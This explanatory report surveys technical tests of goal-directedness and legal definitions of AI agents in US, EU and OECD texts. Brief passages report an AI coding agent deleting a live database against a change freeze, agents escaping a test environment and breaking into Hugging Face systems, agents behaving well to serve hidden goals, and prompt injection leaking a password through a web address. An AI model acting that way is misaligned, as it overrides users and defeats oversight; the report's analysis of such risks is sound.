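For their experiments, Orseau and colleagues moved a triangle around a grid with walls and four coloured balloons. The candidate goals were to reach each of the balloons. The candidate rules could take account only of the triangle's last move and what was directly in front of it. When the triangle went straight to the magenta balloon, its moves had a probability of about $1.2 \times 10^{-5}$ under the goal-based description and $1.3 \times 10^{-8}$ under the mechanical one, so

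$$P(\text{agent} \mid x, y) \approx \frac{1.2 \times 10^{-5}}{1.2 \times 10^{-5} + 1.3 \times 10^{-8}} \approx 0.999$$

When the system ran in circles, the probability that it was a device was almost 1. When it moved at random, that probability was 0.92, although neither the device description nor the agent description predicted its moves well. The formula only compares the two descriptions, so it can't reject both.

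The answer also depends on the observer's list of possible agents. In another run, the triangle headed for the magenta balloon and then turned towards the green one. If the list included agents that change their goals, the triangle was almost certainly an agent; otherwise, the mechanical description fitted better. Orseau and colleagues accept this kind of dependence and call their definition "relative".

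A thermostat can be described about equally simply as a device that switches on when it's too cold or as an agent that tries to keep the room near a target temperature, so Orseau and colleagues place it on the "knife edge" between the two.

### Changing what an action does

*Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) defines agents, roughly, as systems that would change their policy if their actions affected the world differently. A firm, for example, would change its prices if it learned that its customers had become more sensitive to price. The paper criticises Orseau and colleagues' method for considering only what a system actually does, using the example of a rock that happens to be the right size to block a pipe. The rock is perfectly suited to stopping water, but only by accident, since it would stay the same if the pipe were wider.

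Their main example is a mouse in the middle of three squares. It chooses to go left or right ($D$), which affects its position ($X$), which affects whether it gets some cheese ($U$). The causal graph is $D \to X \to U$. The floor is icy, so the mouse ends up where it intended with probability $p = 0.75$ and otherwise slips the opposite way. The cheese is on the right with probability $q = 0.9$. If the mouse chooses right,

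$$P(\text{cheese}) = pq + (1-p)(1-q) = 0.675 + 0.025 = 0.70$$

If it chooses left, the probability is 0.30. If a researcher changes $q$ to 0.1, the two probabilities swap, and a mouse that seeks the cheese starts going left once it has had enough trials to learn of the change.

To represent this change, Kenton and colleagues add a second layer to the graph. Each variable gets a "mechanism", marked with a tilde, that determines how the variable behaves. $\tilde D$ is the mouse's rule for choosing, $\tilde X$ is the slipperiness $p$, and $\tilde U$ is the cheese's usual location $q$. The researcher changes one mechanism at a time, holds the others fixed, and draws an arrow wherever another mechanism responds:

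$$\tilde X \to \tilde D, \qquad \tilde U \to \tilde D$$

Further experiments separate the mouse's goal from its means. If the mouse's position no longer affects whether it gets the cheese, it stops responding to changes in the ice, so its position was only a means. If its choice no longer affects anything, it also stops responding to the cheese's location, so it was choosing for the sake of the result. The algorithm then labels $D$ a decision and $U$ the mouse's utility, which is what it is trying to obtain.

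The same method can be applied to a thermostat with a target of 20 °C. Here $D$ is the heating switch, $X$ is the room temperature and $U$ is how close the room is to the target. Suppose someone alters the heater so that it cools the room by one degree at each step. At 17 °C the thermostat switches the heater on, and it leaves the heater on as the room falls to 16 °C and then 15 °C. The thermostat's rule $\tilde D$ did not change when $\tilde X$ changed, so there is no arrow between them and the thermostat is not an agent.

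The system can also include the thermostat's designers. If they knew before they started that the heater would cool the room, they would build a thermostat that switches it on when the room is too warm. The thermostat's rule therefore depends on the heater's effect, so the arrow from $\tilde X$ to $\tilde D$ appears, and the thermostat together with its design process counts as an agent.

Kenton and colleagues reach a similar conclusion about reinforcement learning. The training process is an agent, but the trained policy usually isn't one by itself, because it no longer adapts. It is less clear whether language-model agents meet the definition. A coding agent's weights are fixed, but if its user tells it that the "delete" command now only archives files, it will probably use the command differently. This could be a new policy or the old policy applied to a new input. *Discovering Agents*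 doesn't settle the question for these systems. The informal version of the definition quoted in *Agentic AI Needs a Systems Theory* (2025), which is based on whether a system would adapt if it were "aware" of the change, seems to favour counting the coding agent.

The method can also reveal influence that developers didn't intend. Some researchers proposed training a recommender on clicks predicted by a model of the user, instead of on real clicks, to remove its incentive to push people towards extreme views. But developers usually build such a model from past user data, so if people started reacting differently to recommendations, the predictions would change, and so would the recommender's policy. Kenton and colleagues conclude that the recommender may therefore still be influencing people's opinions in a goal-directed way.

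The test's result depends on which variables the researcher includes in the graph. If the researcher leaves out the cheese, for example, the mouse's position looks like its goal. The algorithm also merges a human and a robot with the same goal into a single agent, which would be a problem when several sub-agents work on one task. The proof that the algorithm is correct assumes that agents respond optimally to every change.

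### A score for goal-directedness

MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, replace the yes-or-no answer with a score called maximum entropy goal-directedness (MEG). It measures how much better an observer can predict a system's choices by assuming a particular goal than by guessing at random:

$$\mathrm{MEG}_U(\pi) = \max_{\pi' \in \Pi_U} \; \mathbb{E}_{\pi}\left[\sum_{D}\left(\ln \pi'(D \mid \mathrm{Pa}_D) - \ln \frac{1}{|D|}\right)\right]$$

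Here $\pi$ is the system's actual policy, and $U$ is a utility function, which scores each outcome by how well it serves the assumed goal. $\mathrm{Pa}_D$ is the information available at decision $D$, and $|D|$ is the number of options. The set $\Pi_U$ contains, for each achievable level of success, the most random policy that achieves it. Choosing the most random policy avoids extra assumptions about how the system behaves. Including every level of success allows a system that pursues its goal poorly to still count as goal-directed.

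Suppose a mouse can see whether the cheese is on its left or right, and goes towards it 80% of the time. The policy in $\Pi_U$ that best predicts this also goes towards the cheese 80% of the time, so

$$\mathrm{MEG}_U = 0.8\ln 0.8 + 0.2\ln 0.2 - \ln 0.5 \approx 0.19$$

A mouse that always goes to the cheese scores 0.69, and so does one that always avoids it, because both behaviours are equally predictable from the goal. A mouse that chooses at random scores 0. MacDermott and colleagues mention that giving avoidance a negative sign would distinguish it from pursuit. By the same arithmetic, a thermostat that always chooses correctly between on and off gets the maximum score for keeping the room near its target, although it fails Kenton and colleagues' test.

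To calculate MEG, an assessor has to supply a candidate goal, a family of goals, or at least the variables the goal might concern. The assessor also has to run different policies in the system's environment, because records of past behaviour aren't enough. MacDermott and colleagues did this in a small grid world and warn that the calculation may be intractable in complex settings.

A poor choice of variables can make the score meaningless. For example, a program that always gives the same output for the same input is perfectly goal-directed towards producing those outputs. This is a mathematical version of the problem that every program seems to have an implicit objective. MacDermott and colleagues avoid this problem by leaving the system's own actions out of the goal, and they say there is little point in scoring a language model against the text it writes. A low score is also hard to interpret,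 because it may only mean that nobody tested the right goal.

Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, doubt that any list of goals can be precise enough. For example, a mouse might want a particular piece of cheese, any cheese, or just to stop being hungry. If a second mouse competes for the cheese, each mouse's best move depends on what the other will do, and the computation needed to find it grows exponentially with the number of possible decisions. They conclude that goal-directedness isn't an objective, measurable property, and that a goal-directedness score measures only how well a formal model fits a system.

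That seems right, but the scores could still be useful. A regulator could specify which goals and variables to test, then compare systems on the same basis without settling which goals any of them really has. The second mouse is a more serious problem, since many AI agents work alongside people and other agents.

### Testing language models

A system may do badly at a task because it can't do better or because it isn't making full use of its abilities. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, try to separate the two. They define goal-directedness as

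$$\mathrm{GD} = \frac{\mathbb{E}[R] - \mathbb{E}[R_0]}{\mathbb{E}[R^*_c] - \mathbb{E}[R_0]}$$

where $R$ is the model's result, $R_0$ is the result of acting at random, and $R^*_c$ is the best result possible with the model's own abilities. Suppose a model has to build the tallest tower it can from two of four blocks. Random choices give an average of 15 cm, the model's measuring skills should allow 16.8 cm, and it achieves 15.9 cm. Its score is then $0.9/1.8 = 0.5$. A model with poor measuring skills could still score 1 by making full use of them.

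The experiments took place in a simulated world with three to five blocks. Each measurement of a block was noisy, but a model could repeat it any number of times. One task was to build the tallest two-block tower. Another was to divide blocks of known heights into two towers as equal in height as possible. A third also required building the towers, with random errors and irrelevant passages from Wikipedia added. The last task also required measuring the blocks. Everitt and colleagues tested each skill separately as well, and used the results to simulate what full effort would achieve.

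Tests in March and April 2025 covered eight models from Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic. None was fully goal-directed on the two tasks that required measuring, although Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash came close enough that the difference could be due to chance. Every model took fewer measurements per block when measuring was part of a larger task. In one run, Gemini 1.5 Pro measured each block once, wrote that it should probably take more measurements, and then started building without taking them. Telling a model to "really go for it" helped only a little.

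The models ranked in roughly the same order on all four tasks, which suggests the score measures something fairly stable. But developers have since replaced these models, and the study left out reasoning models because they often made up the environment's responses. The method also assumes that a model tries harder on a short task than on a long one. It measures only how well a model pursues the goal in the prompt, so a model trained to finish quickly could score low for pursuing a different goal well.

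More recently, Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, studied both the behaviour and the internal representations of OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B as it moved through grids to a goal square. Rotating or mirroring the grid did not significantly affect its performance. When it needed a key to open a door, it reached the goal every time. But when the researchers removed the door, it still picked up the useless key in 17% of runs, and 75% of its mistaken moves were towards the key. They suggest that the model may have learned from games to associate keys with progress. If so, this is a small example of an implicit objective from training data interfering with the one in the prompt.

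Arghal and colleagues then trained a second, smaller network to reconstruct the grid from the model's internal activations, the numbers it computes while processing a prompt. The reconstructed maps were blurry but usually put the model and the goal near their true positions. On average, about 58% of the moves that were wrong on the real grid were right on the reconstructed map. Some of the failures may therefore reflect a mistaken picture of the grid rather than a lack of goal-directedness.

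This evidence is suggestive but not conclusive. Overall, the model's moves fitted the real grid slightly better than the reconstructed one. The researchers got a better fit by allowing several possible positions for the model and the goal, but this also let more moves count as correct. The model's choices changed only when the researchers edited the activations in every layer at once, so they haven't shown that the maps they found cause its behaviour.

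### Profiles with several dimensions

Kasirzadeh and Gabriel (2025), in *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance*, compare seven definitions of agents from computer science and propose grading systems on four dimensions. Autonomy is the capacity to act without outside direction or control. Efficacy concerns a system's causal influence on its surroundings, goal complexity concerns how demanding its goals are, and generality concerns the range of areas in which it can work. Their autonomy scale, adapted from the levels of driving automation, starts with systems that can act only as someone dictates.

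Profiles of AlphaGo, ChatGPT-3.5, Claude 3.5 Sonnet with tools, and Waymo's driverless cars show why a single scale would be misleading. AlphaGo pursues a difficult goal but only in one game. ChatGPT-3.5 could discuss almost anything but, without tools, could only write text. A Waymo car can injure people, but driving is all it can do. Separate dimensions also help explain why calling a thermostat an "agent" seems technically correct but rather odd. It works for years without supervision but has one simple goal and one narrow use, so it would rate high on autonomy and low on goal complexity and generality.

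Kasirzadeh and Gabriel argue that without such grades, regulators may apply the same standards to very different agents. Profiles would help, but someone would still have to decide which duties each grade brings. A system's efficacy also depends on the permissions a customer gives it.

### What a regulator could use

The table shows how each test treats an ordinary thermostat and what an assessor needs to apply it. It includes the EU's definition for comparison.

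| Test | Thermostat | What the assessor needs |
|---|---|---|
| Russell and Norvig | Agent | A description of its inputs and actions |
| Franklin and Graesser | Agent | The same, plus whether it runs over time and affects its own later input |
| Orseau and colleagues | Borderline | A record of its behaviour, with candidate goals and rules |
| Kenton and colleagues | Agent only together with its designers | The ability to change what its actions do |
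| MacDermott and colleagues | Maximum score for keeping to its target | Candidate goals or variables, and access to its environment |
| EU AI Act | Probably not an AI system, because people wrote its rule | A description of how it produces outputs |

A regulator that must classify thousands of products could not run Kenton and colleagues' experiments on each one. A developer could run something similar on its own agent, for example by changing what a tool does in a simulation, telling the agent about the change, and checking whether it adapts. MEG is better suited to testing a specific suspicion, such as that a recommender is trying to change its users' preferences. Neither method is safe to rely on alone because, as Arghal and colleagues point out, a system with harmful goals might behave well when doing so serves those goals.

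A lawyer with a good technical description of a system can usually apply the legal definition without experiments or a list of candidate goals, although the meaning of "infers" is disputed. But the definition doesn't distinguish agents from other AI systems.

Franklin and Graesser's condition that a system's actions affect its later input is probably the most useful technical criterion for identifying agents. An assessor can check from a system's design whether it acts through tools and receives the results. The condition alone is too broad because it covers an ordinary thermostat, but a law could exclude thermostats by applying the condition only to systems that already meet the definition of an AI system. The strictness of the rules could then depend on a system's autonomy and efficacy.

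## Official definitions written for AI agents

Most official definitions of AI agents date from 2025 or later. Several come close to Franklin and Graesser's condition that a system's actions affect its later input. They differ over whether to describe what an agent does or what it contains, and over whether a single agent is enough. American law has defined software agents for much longer, in a definition that doesn't mention AI.

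### Two older American texts

The E-SIGN Act of 2000 gives electronic contracts and signatures legal force in the United States. In title 15 of the U.S. Code, it defines an "electronic agent" as a program or similar automated tool that works "independently" when it starts an action or responds to electronic records or performances, without a person reviewing the action or taking part in it at the time.

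This definition does not refer to objectives, inference or environments. A web shop's order system is an electronic agent if it checks a stock list and accepts an order with no person involved. The law firm Baker McKenzie thinks the definition is also broad enough to cover modern AI agents. Under the act, nobody can deny a contract legal effect solely because an electronic agent helped to form it, as long as the agent's action is "legally attributable to the person to be bound". Courts have to decide when an action is attributable. For example, if a company's agent orders 100 printers instead of 10, the act doesn't settle who pays for the extra 90.

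The act's test of independence is more exact than "varying levels of autonomy" because it applies to one action at a time. Suppose an agent buys paper without approval but needs its user to click before it buys furniture. It is an electronic agent when it buys the paper. Whether it is one when it buys the furniture is arguable, since the act also covers actions that lack review only "in part", and the agent may have chosen the furniture by itself.

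By contrast, the 2019 defence authorisation act mentions agents only as a kind of AI, in one of the five alternative descriptions in section 238(g). An agent that doesn't plan could fall outside that description but still qualify as AI under another, which covers systems that perform tasks in unpredictable circumstances "without significant human oversight". Dalton, in *John S. McCain National Defense Authorization Act*, points out that the act sets no threshold for "significant" and that the five descriptions could cover conventional automation.

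That breadth did little harm in its original setting. The Congressional Research Service's *Artificial Intelligence and National Security* (2019) describes the definition as being for the purposes of section 238. Dalton says it helped the Defense Department coordinate its AI work and track its spending, but considers it much less suitable for regulation. The definition also treats agents no differently from other AI systems.

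### NIST's definition by parts

In January 2026, NIST asked developers and security researchers how to protect AI agents from attack. In its request for information, NIST describes an AI agent system as consisting of "at least one generative AI model and scaffolding software" that gives the model tools to take a range of discretionary actions. The system may also include sub-agents. NIST treats "AI agents" and "agentic AI" as other names for these systems.

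An assessor could check most of this from a diagram of the system, but deciding whether an action is "discretionary" takes more thought. Suppose a company's software sends every customer complaint to a language model for a summary and then always files the summary in a database. The model has a scaffold, but it doesn't choose any action. If the model could instead decide whether to issue a refund, send a reply or alert a manager, its actions would be discretionary.

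The word "generative" narrows the definition considerably. A warehouse robot that learned its movements by trial and error might have no generative model, and neither might a program that trades shares on the predictions of an older kind of machine learning, though both act on the world and can do expensive damage. The restriction makes some sense for NIST's purpose, since one of its main concerns is indirect prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in a web page or email that the agent will read. A legislature that copied the definition into a general law on agents would leave out those that have no generative model.

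NIST also asked for responses only about systems whose actions can cause "persistent changes outside of the AI agent system itself". It excluded chatbots and systems that look up documents for a language model, unless somebody has set them up to act autonomously. An agent that adds a meeting to a calendar is in scope. A research agent that only reads web pages and writes a report has all the parts of an agent system but seems to be out of scope, because it doesn't change the pages.

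Even reading a web page can cause a persistent change outside the system. To fetch a page, an agent sends the page's address to a server, which usually keeps a record of it. An attacker could use a hidden instruction to make the agent put a password into the address, and the password would then stay in the attacker's records. Taken literally, NIST's scope may therefore include any agent that can open a web address of its own choosing. That is probably right for a study of security, but it makes the scope broader than it first appears.

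NIST's description for the general public is looser. *What is agentic AI?* refers to systems that make decisions independently, learn from interactions and adapt to changing environments. It doesn't mention tools or external changes. If learning is a requirement, a film recommender that retrains nightly on its users' clicks fits that part better than a coding agent with fixed weights. The page is probably just an informal introduction, but a reader who looked up "agentic AI" on NIST's website could think the term covers a different category of systems from the one in the request.

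NIST's *Announcing the "AI Agent Standards Initiative" for Interoperable and Secure Innovation*, from February 2026, gives a third description of agents, calling them AI "capable of autonomous actions". The initiative is meant to produce technical standards, and NIST sought comments on a related paper about how agents should identify themselves and show what they have permission to do. As of early December 2026, NIST doesn't appear to have adopted a formal definition.

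### One agent or several

NIST treats "AI agents" and "agentic AI" as synonyms, but the OECD distinguishes between them. The OECD's February 2026 working paper *The agentic AI landscape and its conceptual foundations* identifies the features that existing definitions mention most often and matches them to the elements of the OECD's definition of an AI system.

In the resulting description, *AI agents* perceive and act on their environment with a degree of autonomy. They pursue specific goals, using tools "as needed", and adjust when their inputs or circumstances change. The term *agentic AI* generally means several coordinated agents that divide tasks and pursue complex objectives over long periods with minimal supervision. In its summary of the paper, *Can we create a clear understanding of what agentic AI is*, the OECD insists that the terms are not interchangeable.

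The OECD's description of an AI agent includes acting, which its general definition of an AI system doesn't. It is also wider than NIST's, because it doesn't require a generative model, and "as needed" suggests that an agent can work without tools. The warehouse robot would qualify, but a thermostat probably wouldn't, because the description builds on the OECD's definition of an AI system, which requires inference.

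The OECD's description of agentic AI combines the number of agents with how long they work, how complex their goals are and how closely people supervise them. These features don't always occur together. For example, one coding agent can work unsupervised for hours on unfamiliar software, while three agents can spend twenty seconds reading, checking and summarizing an invoice while an accountant watches. Neither system clearly fits the description. The OECD was describing how people use the term, and a count of commonly mentioned features can't establish which of them a law should depend on. CNIL's *Agentic AI* (2026), an article from the French data protection authority, notes that the OECD paper lists around ten definitions and that none is universally accepted.

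Other public bodies are divided on the same point. The table uses wording that Osmond and Jego quote or report, except in the entries for NIST and the OECD.

| Body | Term | Main features | Is one agent enough? |
|---|---|---|---|
| NIST, 2026 | AI agent system | Generative model, scaffold and tools | Yes |
| OECD, 2026 | AI agent | Perceives, acts and adapts | Yes |
| OECD, 2026 | Agentic AI | Coordinated agents with complex goals | Generally not |
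| European Data Protection Supervisor | Agentic AI | An orchestrator that directs sub-agents | No |
| European Commission, landscape report | Agentic AI | "a multi-agent system" | No |
| UK Information Commissioner's Office | Agentic AI | Language models combined with other tools | Apparently yes |
| New Zealand's business ministry | Agentic AI | Performs tasks for a user with available tools | Yes |

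The European Data Protection Supervisor, which oversees how EU institutions handle personal data, and the UK Information Commissioner's Office, which regulates both companies and public bodies, use the term "agentic AI" differently. A rule that applied only to "agentic AI" would cover a single shopping agent in the British sense but not in the European one. The British office acknowledges that the term has no legal definition.

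The survey's entry for Singapore is a 2020 framework that describes the human role instead of defining agents. It has a "human-out-of-the-loop" category for systems whose decisions take effect without human oversight. The same software could be in that category at one company and outside it at another. The framework predates ChatGPT, so it is poor evidence of how Singapore's officials would define an agent now.

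Osmond and Jego call the requirement for several agents a categorical error. They argue that a single model with tools can erase a live database, while a group of models that only exchange messages may have very little effect. They are right that the number of agents is a bad measure of danger. Agents are also hard to count, because a developer can run one model twice with different instructions and call the result either one agent or two.

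*Senator Warner Makes a First Foray into Agentic AI Regulation* (Goodman, 2026) cites a warning that when agents interact, people may be unable to trace a bad outcome to the agent responsible. That risk could justify extra record-keeping for systems with several agents, but it doesn't justify excluding single agents from the definition.

### How far the survey of definitions can be trusted

Osmond and Jego compared eleven documents with material from six developers: Anthropic, Google Cloud, OpenAI, Microsoft, C3.ai and Meta. They object to the requirement for several agents, to treating autonomy as a matter of degree, to describing saved notes as learning, and to human vocabulary such as "reason" and "decide". They want regulators to look at what constrains an agent, including its tool permissions, its instructions and the barriers between it and other systems.

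Osmond and Jego's finding that no framework captures the technology is a limited criticism of the frameworks. Four of the eleven entries (the EU AI Act, the OECD and G7 texts, NIST's 2023 framework and Singapore's 2020 framework) were not written to define agents. Two others are a bank's press release and an academic paper. For the British regulator, Osmond and Jego relied on a law firm's summary and a blog post. Their article is dated 31 March 2026 but doesn't discuss NIST's January request, which is closer to what they recommend than any of the eleven entries.

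Osmond and Jego's use of developers' web pages as a yardstick is also questionable, because those pages are partly marketing. The definition they derive from them describes an agentic system in human terms, such as "perceiving context" and "planning". A more serious problem is that it describes the system as "operating within prescribed instructions and guardrails".

An agent that ignores its instructions would fail that condition. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection describes a July 2025 case in which Replit's coding agent deleted a live business database, even though its user had ordered a freeze on all changes. Read literally, Osmond and Jego's definition doesn't cover the agent at the moment it deleted the database. Presumably they meant that developers set limits, whether or not the agent keeps to them, but a statute would need that wording.

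### California's SB 1106

Senator Christopher Cabaldon's Senate Bill (SB) 1106 was the most developed attempt to define agentic AI in statute. The California Senate passed it 39 to 0. Its immediate effects would have been small. It would have required the state's Office of Emergency Services to consider agentic AI when making recommendations based on its analysis of threats to critical infrastructure. Cabaldon's larger aim was to create a definition that later laws could use.

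The version of 11 June 2026 applied to "stochastic artificial intelligence", meaning AI whose behaviour is partly random, that was capable of all of the following, alone or together with other agentic AI:

- **Planning:** working towards multistep or abstract objectives by dividing up or delegating tasks, possibly with changes to its own behaviour that depend on outcomes and not on the user's instructions or consent.
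- **Acting:** controlling or executing actions or tasks, running code externally, using external tools, making purchases, or getting into accounts that require a log-in.
- **Leaving:** "Egressing the network or shell" of the AI system, its user or its principal.

The bill excluded systems that could respond only to direct prompts and instructions and that had neither network egress (the sending of data out of a network) nor access to a shell (a program that passes typed commands to a computer's operating system).

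The committee called this definition "neither simple nor broad", relying largely on objections from the Center for AI and Digital Policy, which supported the bill on condition that legislators change the definition. The Center objected to the word "stochastic", to the requirement that a system meet all three conditions, and to details such as network egress and purchases, which it considered too narrow or likely to become outdated.

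The objection to "stochastic" is easy to illustrate. A language model gives each possible next word a score $z_i$, and the software around it usually turns the scores into probabilities:

$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}}$$

The developer sets $T$, the "temperature". If two words have scores of 2 and 1, the higher-scoring word has a probability of about 0.73 when $T = 1$ and 0.99995 when $T = 0.1$. As $T$ approaches zero, the software always picks the same word. A developer could then argue that the agent was no longer stochastic, even though its tools and permissions had not changed. The argument might fail because the underlying model still produces probabilities, but a regulator would first have to rebut it.

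The Center's own definition replaced "all" with "or", so a system could qualify by planning and executing tasks with little human involvement, or by meeting either the June text's planning condition or its acting condition. But although the Center had complained about gaps, it also required "multiple coordinated AI agents", which would have excluded systems with only one agent, including those that the June text covered with the word "alone".

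The committee sketched its own definition, based on the OECD's paper. It described agentic AI as a system "composed of one or more agents" that can divide up their work, respond to new circumstances, and choose or carry out the steps towards a complex objective. "One or more" avoids the dispute over the number of agents, and the phrase "autonomously or semi-autonomously" allows for agents that sometimes need approval. The definition is partly circular because it defines agentic AI in terms of agents without defining "agent".

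In the end, the committee adopted a replacement from Cabaldon, which went into the bill on 2 July. The new definition covered an AI system that can:

- work towards a multistep or abstract goal by dividing it up, or handing out parts of it, on its own initiative;
- adjust its behaviour "based on results rather than waiting for user instruction or consent"; and
- "act in the world".

The definition no longer included the word "stochastic", and it now listed running code, making purchases and using tools only as examples of acting. The requirement to adjust to results is very close to Franklin and Graesser's condition. The last example of acting, "operating outside its own", was incomplete. The missing noun may have been "network" or "environment".

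California's Department of Technology already had to keep an inventory of the high-risk automated decision systems that state agencies use, and the July version of the bill would also have added agentic AI, as the bill defined it, to that inventory.

### One hospital agent under each draft

A hospital employee might ask an AI agent to fit this week's cancelled operations into next week's timetable. In this example, the agent is a single language model with two tools, one for reading the timetable and one for changing it. It takes the operations one at a time, tries a slot, and looks for another if the surgeon is away. Everything runs on the hospital's own network, and the agent has no shell access and no way to send data outside.

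| Definition | Does it cover the hospital agent? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| SB 1106, June | Probably not | It doesn't leave the network or a shell |
| Center for AI and Digital Policy | No | There is only one agent |
| Committee's sketch | Yes | It plans, adapts and changes the timetable |
| SB 1106, July | Probably | It plans, adjusts to results and acts |
| NIST's request | Yes | It has a model, a scaffold and tools, and the timetable stays changed |
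| OECD, "AI agent" | Yes | It acts on its environment to achieve a goal |
| OECD, "agentic AI" | Generally not | There is only one agent |

The June result is uncertain because it isn't clear what leaving a "shell" means. Programs run commands through a shell and don't normally leave one. If the drafters meant only that the system can affect something beyond its own software, the hospital agent meets that condition whenever it changes the timetable.

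The July version excluded a system that "only responds to direct prompts" and "lacks network egress or shell access", which leaves doubt about whether it covered the hospital agent. The agent lacks both kinds of access and starts work only when somebody asks. But it then picks its own next steps, so it does more than respond to prompts. If starting on request counted as only responding to prompts, the exclusion would remove many of the agents that the main definition describes.

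The exclusion would also have been ambiguous for agents with only one kind of access. A shopping agent that can reach the internet but has no shell "lacks network egress or shell access" only if "or" means that lacking one of the two is enough.

Replacing "all" with "any" would not have been enough to fix the June text. The acting condition included "executing actions or tasks", which a spam filter does when it moves an email to the junk folder. A definition with "any" would have covered the filter, unless the word "stochastic" excluded it, while the definition with "all" missed the hospital agent. The July version still required every condition, but it worked better because nearly all agents plan, adjust and act, while only some can leave a network.

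The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection approved the amended bill 12–0. The Assembly's Appropriations Committee then put it on the suspense file, a list of bills it sets aside because of their cost, and held it there on 13 August 2026. The 2025–26 session has since ended, so a legislator would have to reintroduce the proposal as a new bill.

### Senator Warner's agents

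The Office of Senator Mark Warner's *AI AGENT Act of 2026* (2026), a discussion draft of 29 June, defines a "custodial user agent" by its authorisation rather than by its abilities or parts. It is a "software-based agent" that a user has expressly authorised to deal with a large online platform on the user's behalf. The authorisation has to be transparent, documented, limited in scope and revocable. A platform is large if it had more than 50 million American customers or subscribers in any month of the previous year.

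The draft adopts the 2020 act's definition of artificial intelligence, but its definition of a custodial user agent doesn't use the term, so a simple script that pays a bill on a shopping site every month could qualify. *AI AGENT Act*, a one-page summary from Senator Mark Warner's office, describes an AI agent as perceiving its environment and making decisions with minimal human oversight to reach a defined goal, but the draft's definitions include none of this.

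Rights and duties follow from this permission. Users could choose an agent, and large platforms would have to give it access on the same terms as the user. The company that provides the agent would have to register with the Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer protection agency. The agent could not benefit at the user's expense and would have to record its actions in real time. It could pass its authority to another company's agent only with the user's specific permission, and that agent would then have the same duties. The draft covers groups of agents through this rule on passing authority, and its definition does not specify a number of agents.

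The bill would not cover an agent that has no user. Warner introduced it as S. 5051 on 21 July, the day OpenAI reported that its agents had escaped a test environment and broken into systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026) reports that about 700 agents carried out the attack and that Warner cited it when he presented the bill. No user had authorised these agents to visit a platform, so they would not have been custodial user agents. The draft does forbid conduct that goes against the user's directions, which makes sense only if it still covers an agent that exceeds its user's permission.

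Davis Wright Tremaine also notes that the bill doesn't settle when an agent can legally bind its user. The E-SIGN Act leaves the same question to the courts. The bill also doesn't address agents that operate a user's browser as if they were the user. An online marketplace has already sued the developer of one such agent. According to Baker McKenzie, the court provisionally rejected the argument that the agent automatically shared its user's right to access the site, but the order is on hold during an appeal.

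### Function, parts or permission

S. 5051 was before the Senate Commerce Committee in the summer and doesn't appear to have advanced since. No jurisdiction seems to have enacted a general definition of "AI agent" or "agentic AI" by early December 2026. Osmond and Jego knew of no widely adopted binding definition in March, and the Center for AI and Digital Policy told California's legislators that the state's definition would be the first in U.S. state or federal law.

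Drafters can also use the term without defining it. The *Stealth Bot Prohibition Act* (2026), a House draft from the Office of Representative Laurel Lee about software that visits websites, lists "AI agent" alongside crawlers and spiders as an example of a "bot". That may be enough for a rule about website access, because an agent that reads a page puts much the same load on a server as an ordinary crawler.

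A law about what agents do to people's money, files or medical appointments needs a fuller definition. Definitions that list an agent's parts are easier to check but depend on current technology. NIST's definition would exclude an agent built on a new, non-generative kind of model, even if it did the hospital agent's job in the same way. Definitions based on what an agent does would cover both, but somebody has to decide when a goal is "abstract" or an objective is "complex". The same software might not qualify if it rescheduled one operation but probably would if it rescheduled forty.

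Permission is useful for identifying the person an agent works for, and so who can give it instructions or stop it. But it is a poor basis for a general safety law, because the agents that nobody authorised may be the most dangerous.

A legislature could define agents by function and treat a system's components as evidence that it is an agent. For example, it could presume that a generative model with tools for changing something outside itself is an agent unless the developer proves otherwise. Warner's draft contains a similar presumption about compliance. An agent certified by a recognised body counts as meeting its duties unless someone shows that it doesn't.

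## Which systems each definition covers and what follows in law

Until legislators define AI agents, developers' duties depend mostly on the older definitions of AI systems. Four programs help to compare these definitions. The first is a script that follows fixed rules to pay a company's invoices on the due date if the supplier is on an approved list and the amount is below €500. The second is a bank's credit scorer that uses logistic regression. The third is a chatbot that can only write replies, and the fourth is a coding agent with shell access, which can run almost any command on its user's computer.

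| System | EU AI Act | NIST framework, 2023 | California | NIST's agent request, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Payment script | No. People wrote all its rules | Contested, probably yes. It decides which invoices to pay, and the definition doesn't require inference | Contested, probably not. It has to "infer", but the statute doesn't define the word | No. It has no generative model |
| Credit scorer | Contested, probably yes. Its weights come from data, but the Commission's guidelines may exclude logistic regression | Yes. It makes predictions | Contested, probably yes. Its weights come from data, but the meaning of "infer" is open | No. It has no generative model and no tools |
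| Chatbot without tools | Yes. It infers how to generate content | Yes. Text is an output, although the definition's examples don't include content | Yes. Its replies can influence readers | No. It has no tools |
| Coding agent | Yes. It infers which commands to run | Yes. It makes decisions that change files | Yes. It infers, and its outputs change files | Yes. It has a model, a scaffold and tools, and its changes last |

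Of the four programs, only the payment script and the coding agent act without a person in between, and none of the definitions covers exactly those two. NIST's framework probably covers all four, while the definition in NIST's request for information covers only the coding agent.

It is uncertain whether California's definition covers the script, because the statute has nothing like recital 12 of the AI Act, which excludes systems based on rules that people wrote in full. A court would probably reject a plaintiff's argument that the script infers from an invoice's amount that it should pay, because if comparing a number with a limit were inference, the word would exclude almost nothing. In the EU, the company could turn the script into an AI system by replacing the €500 limit with a model that had learned from past invoices which ones were fraudulent, even though the script would still send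 money in the same way.

### The Commission's position on agents

The AI Act does not treat agents as a separate category, according to the European Commission's help desk page *How are AI agents addressed within the AI Act?*. The Commission considers the Act's definitions of an AI system and a general-purpose AI model "sufficient to cover AI agents". It finds broad agreement only that an agent takes in information from its environment and acts in response. Beyond that, people use the term for different kinds of software.

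An agent usually contains a general-purpose model, so two sets of rules can apply at once. If a small firm builds a coding agent on a large developer's model, Nannini and colleagues explain, the developer has duties for the model and the firm has separate duties for the agent. The firm also needs the developer's documentation, because it must consider the model's known limitations when it assesses the agent's risks.

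In its guidelines on the definition of an AI system, the European Commission expects the "vast majority" of systems that meet the definition to face no requirements under the EU AI Act. Duties arise only if a system involves a prohibited practice, falls under the transparency rules or counts as high-risk.

### Manipulation and transparency

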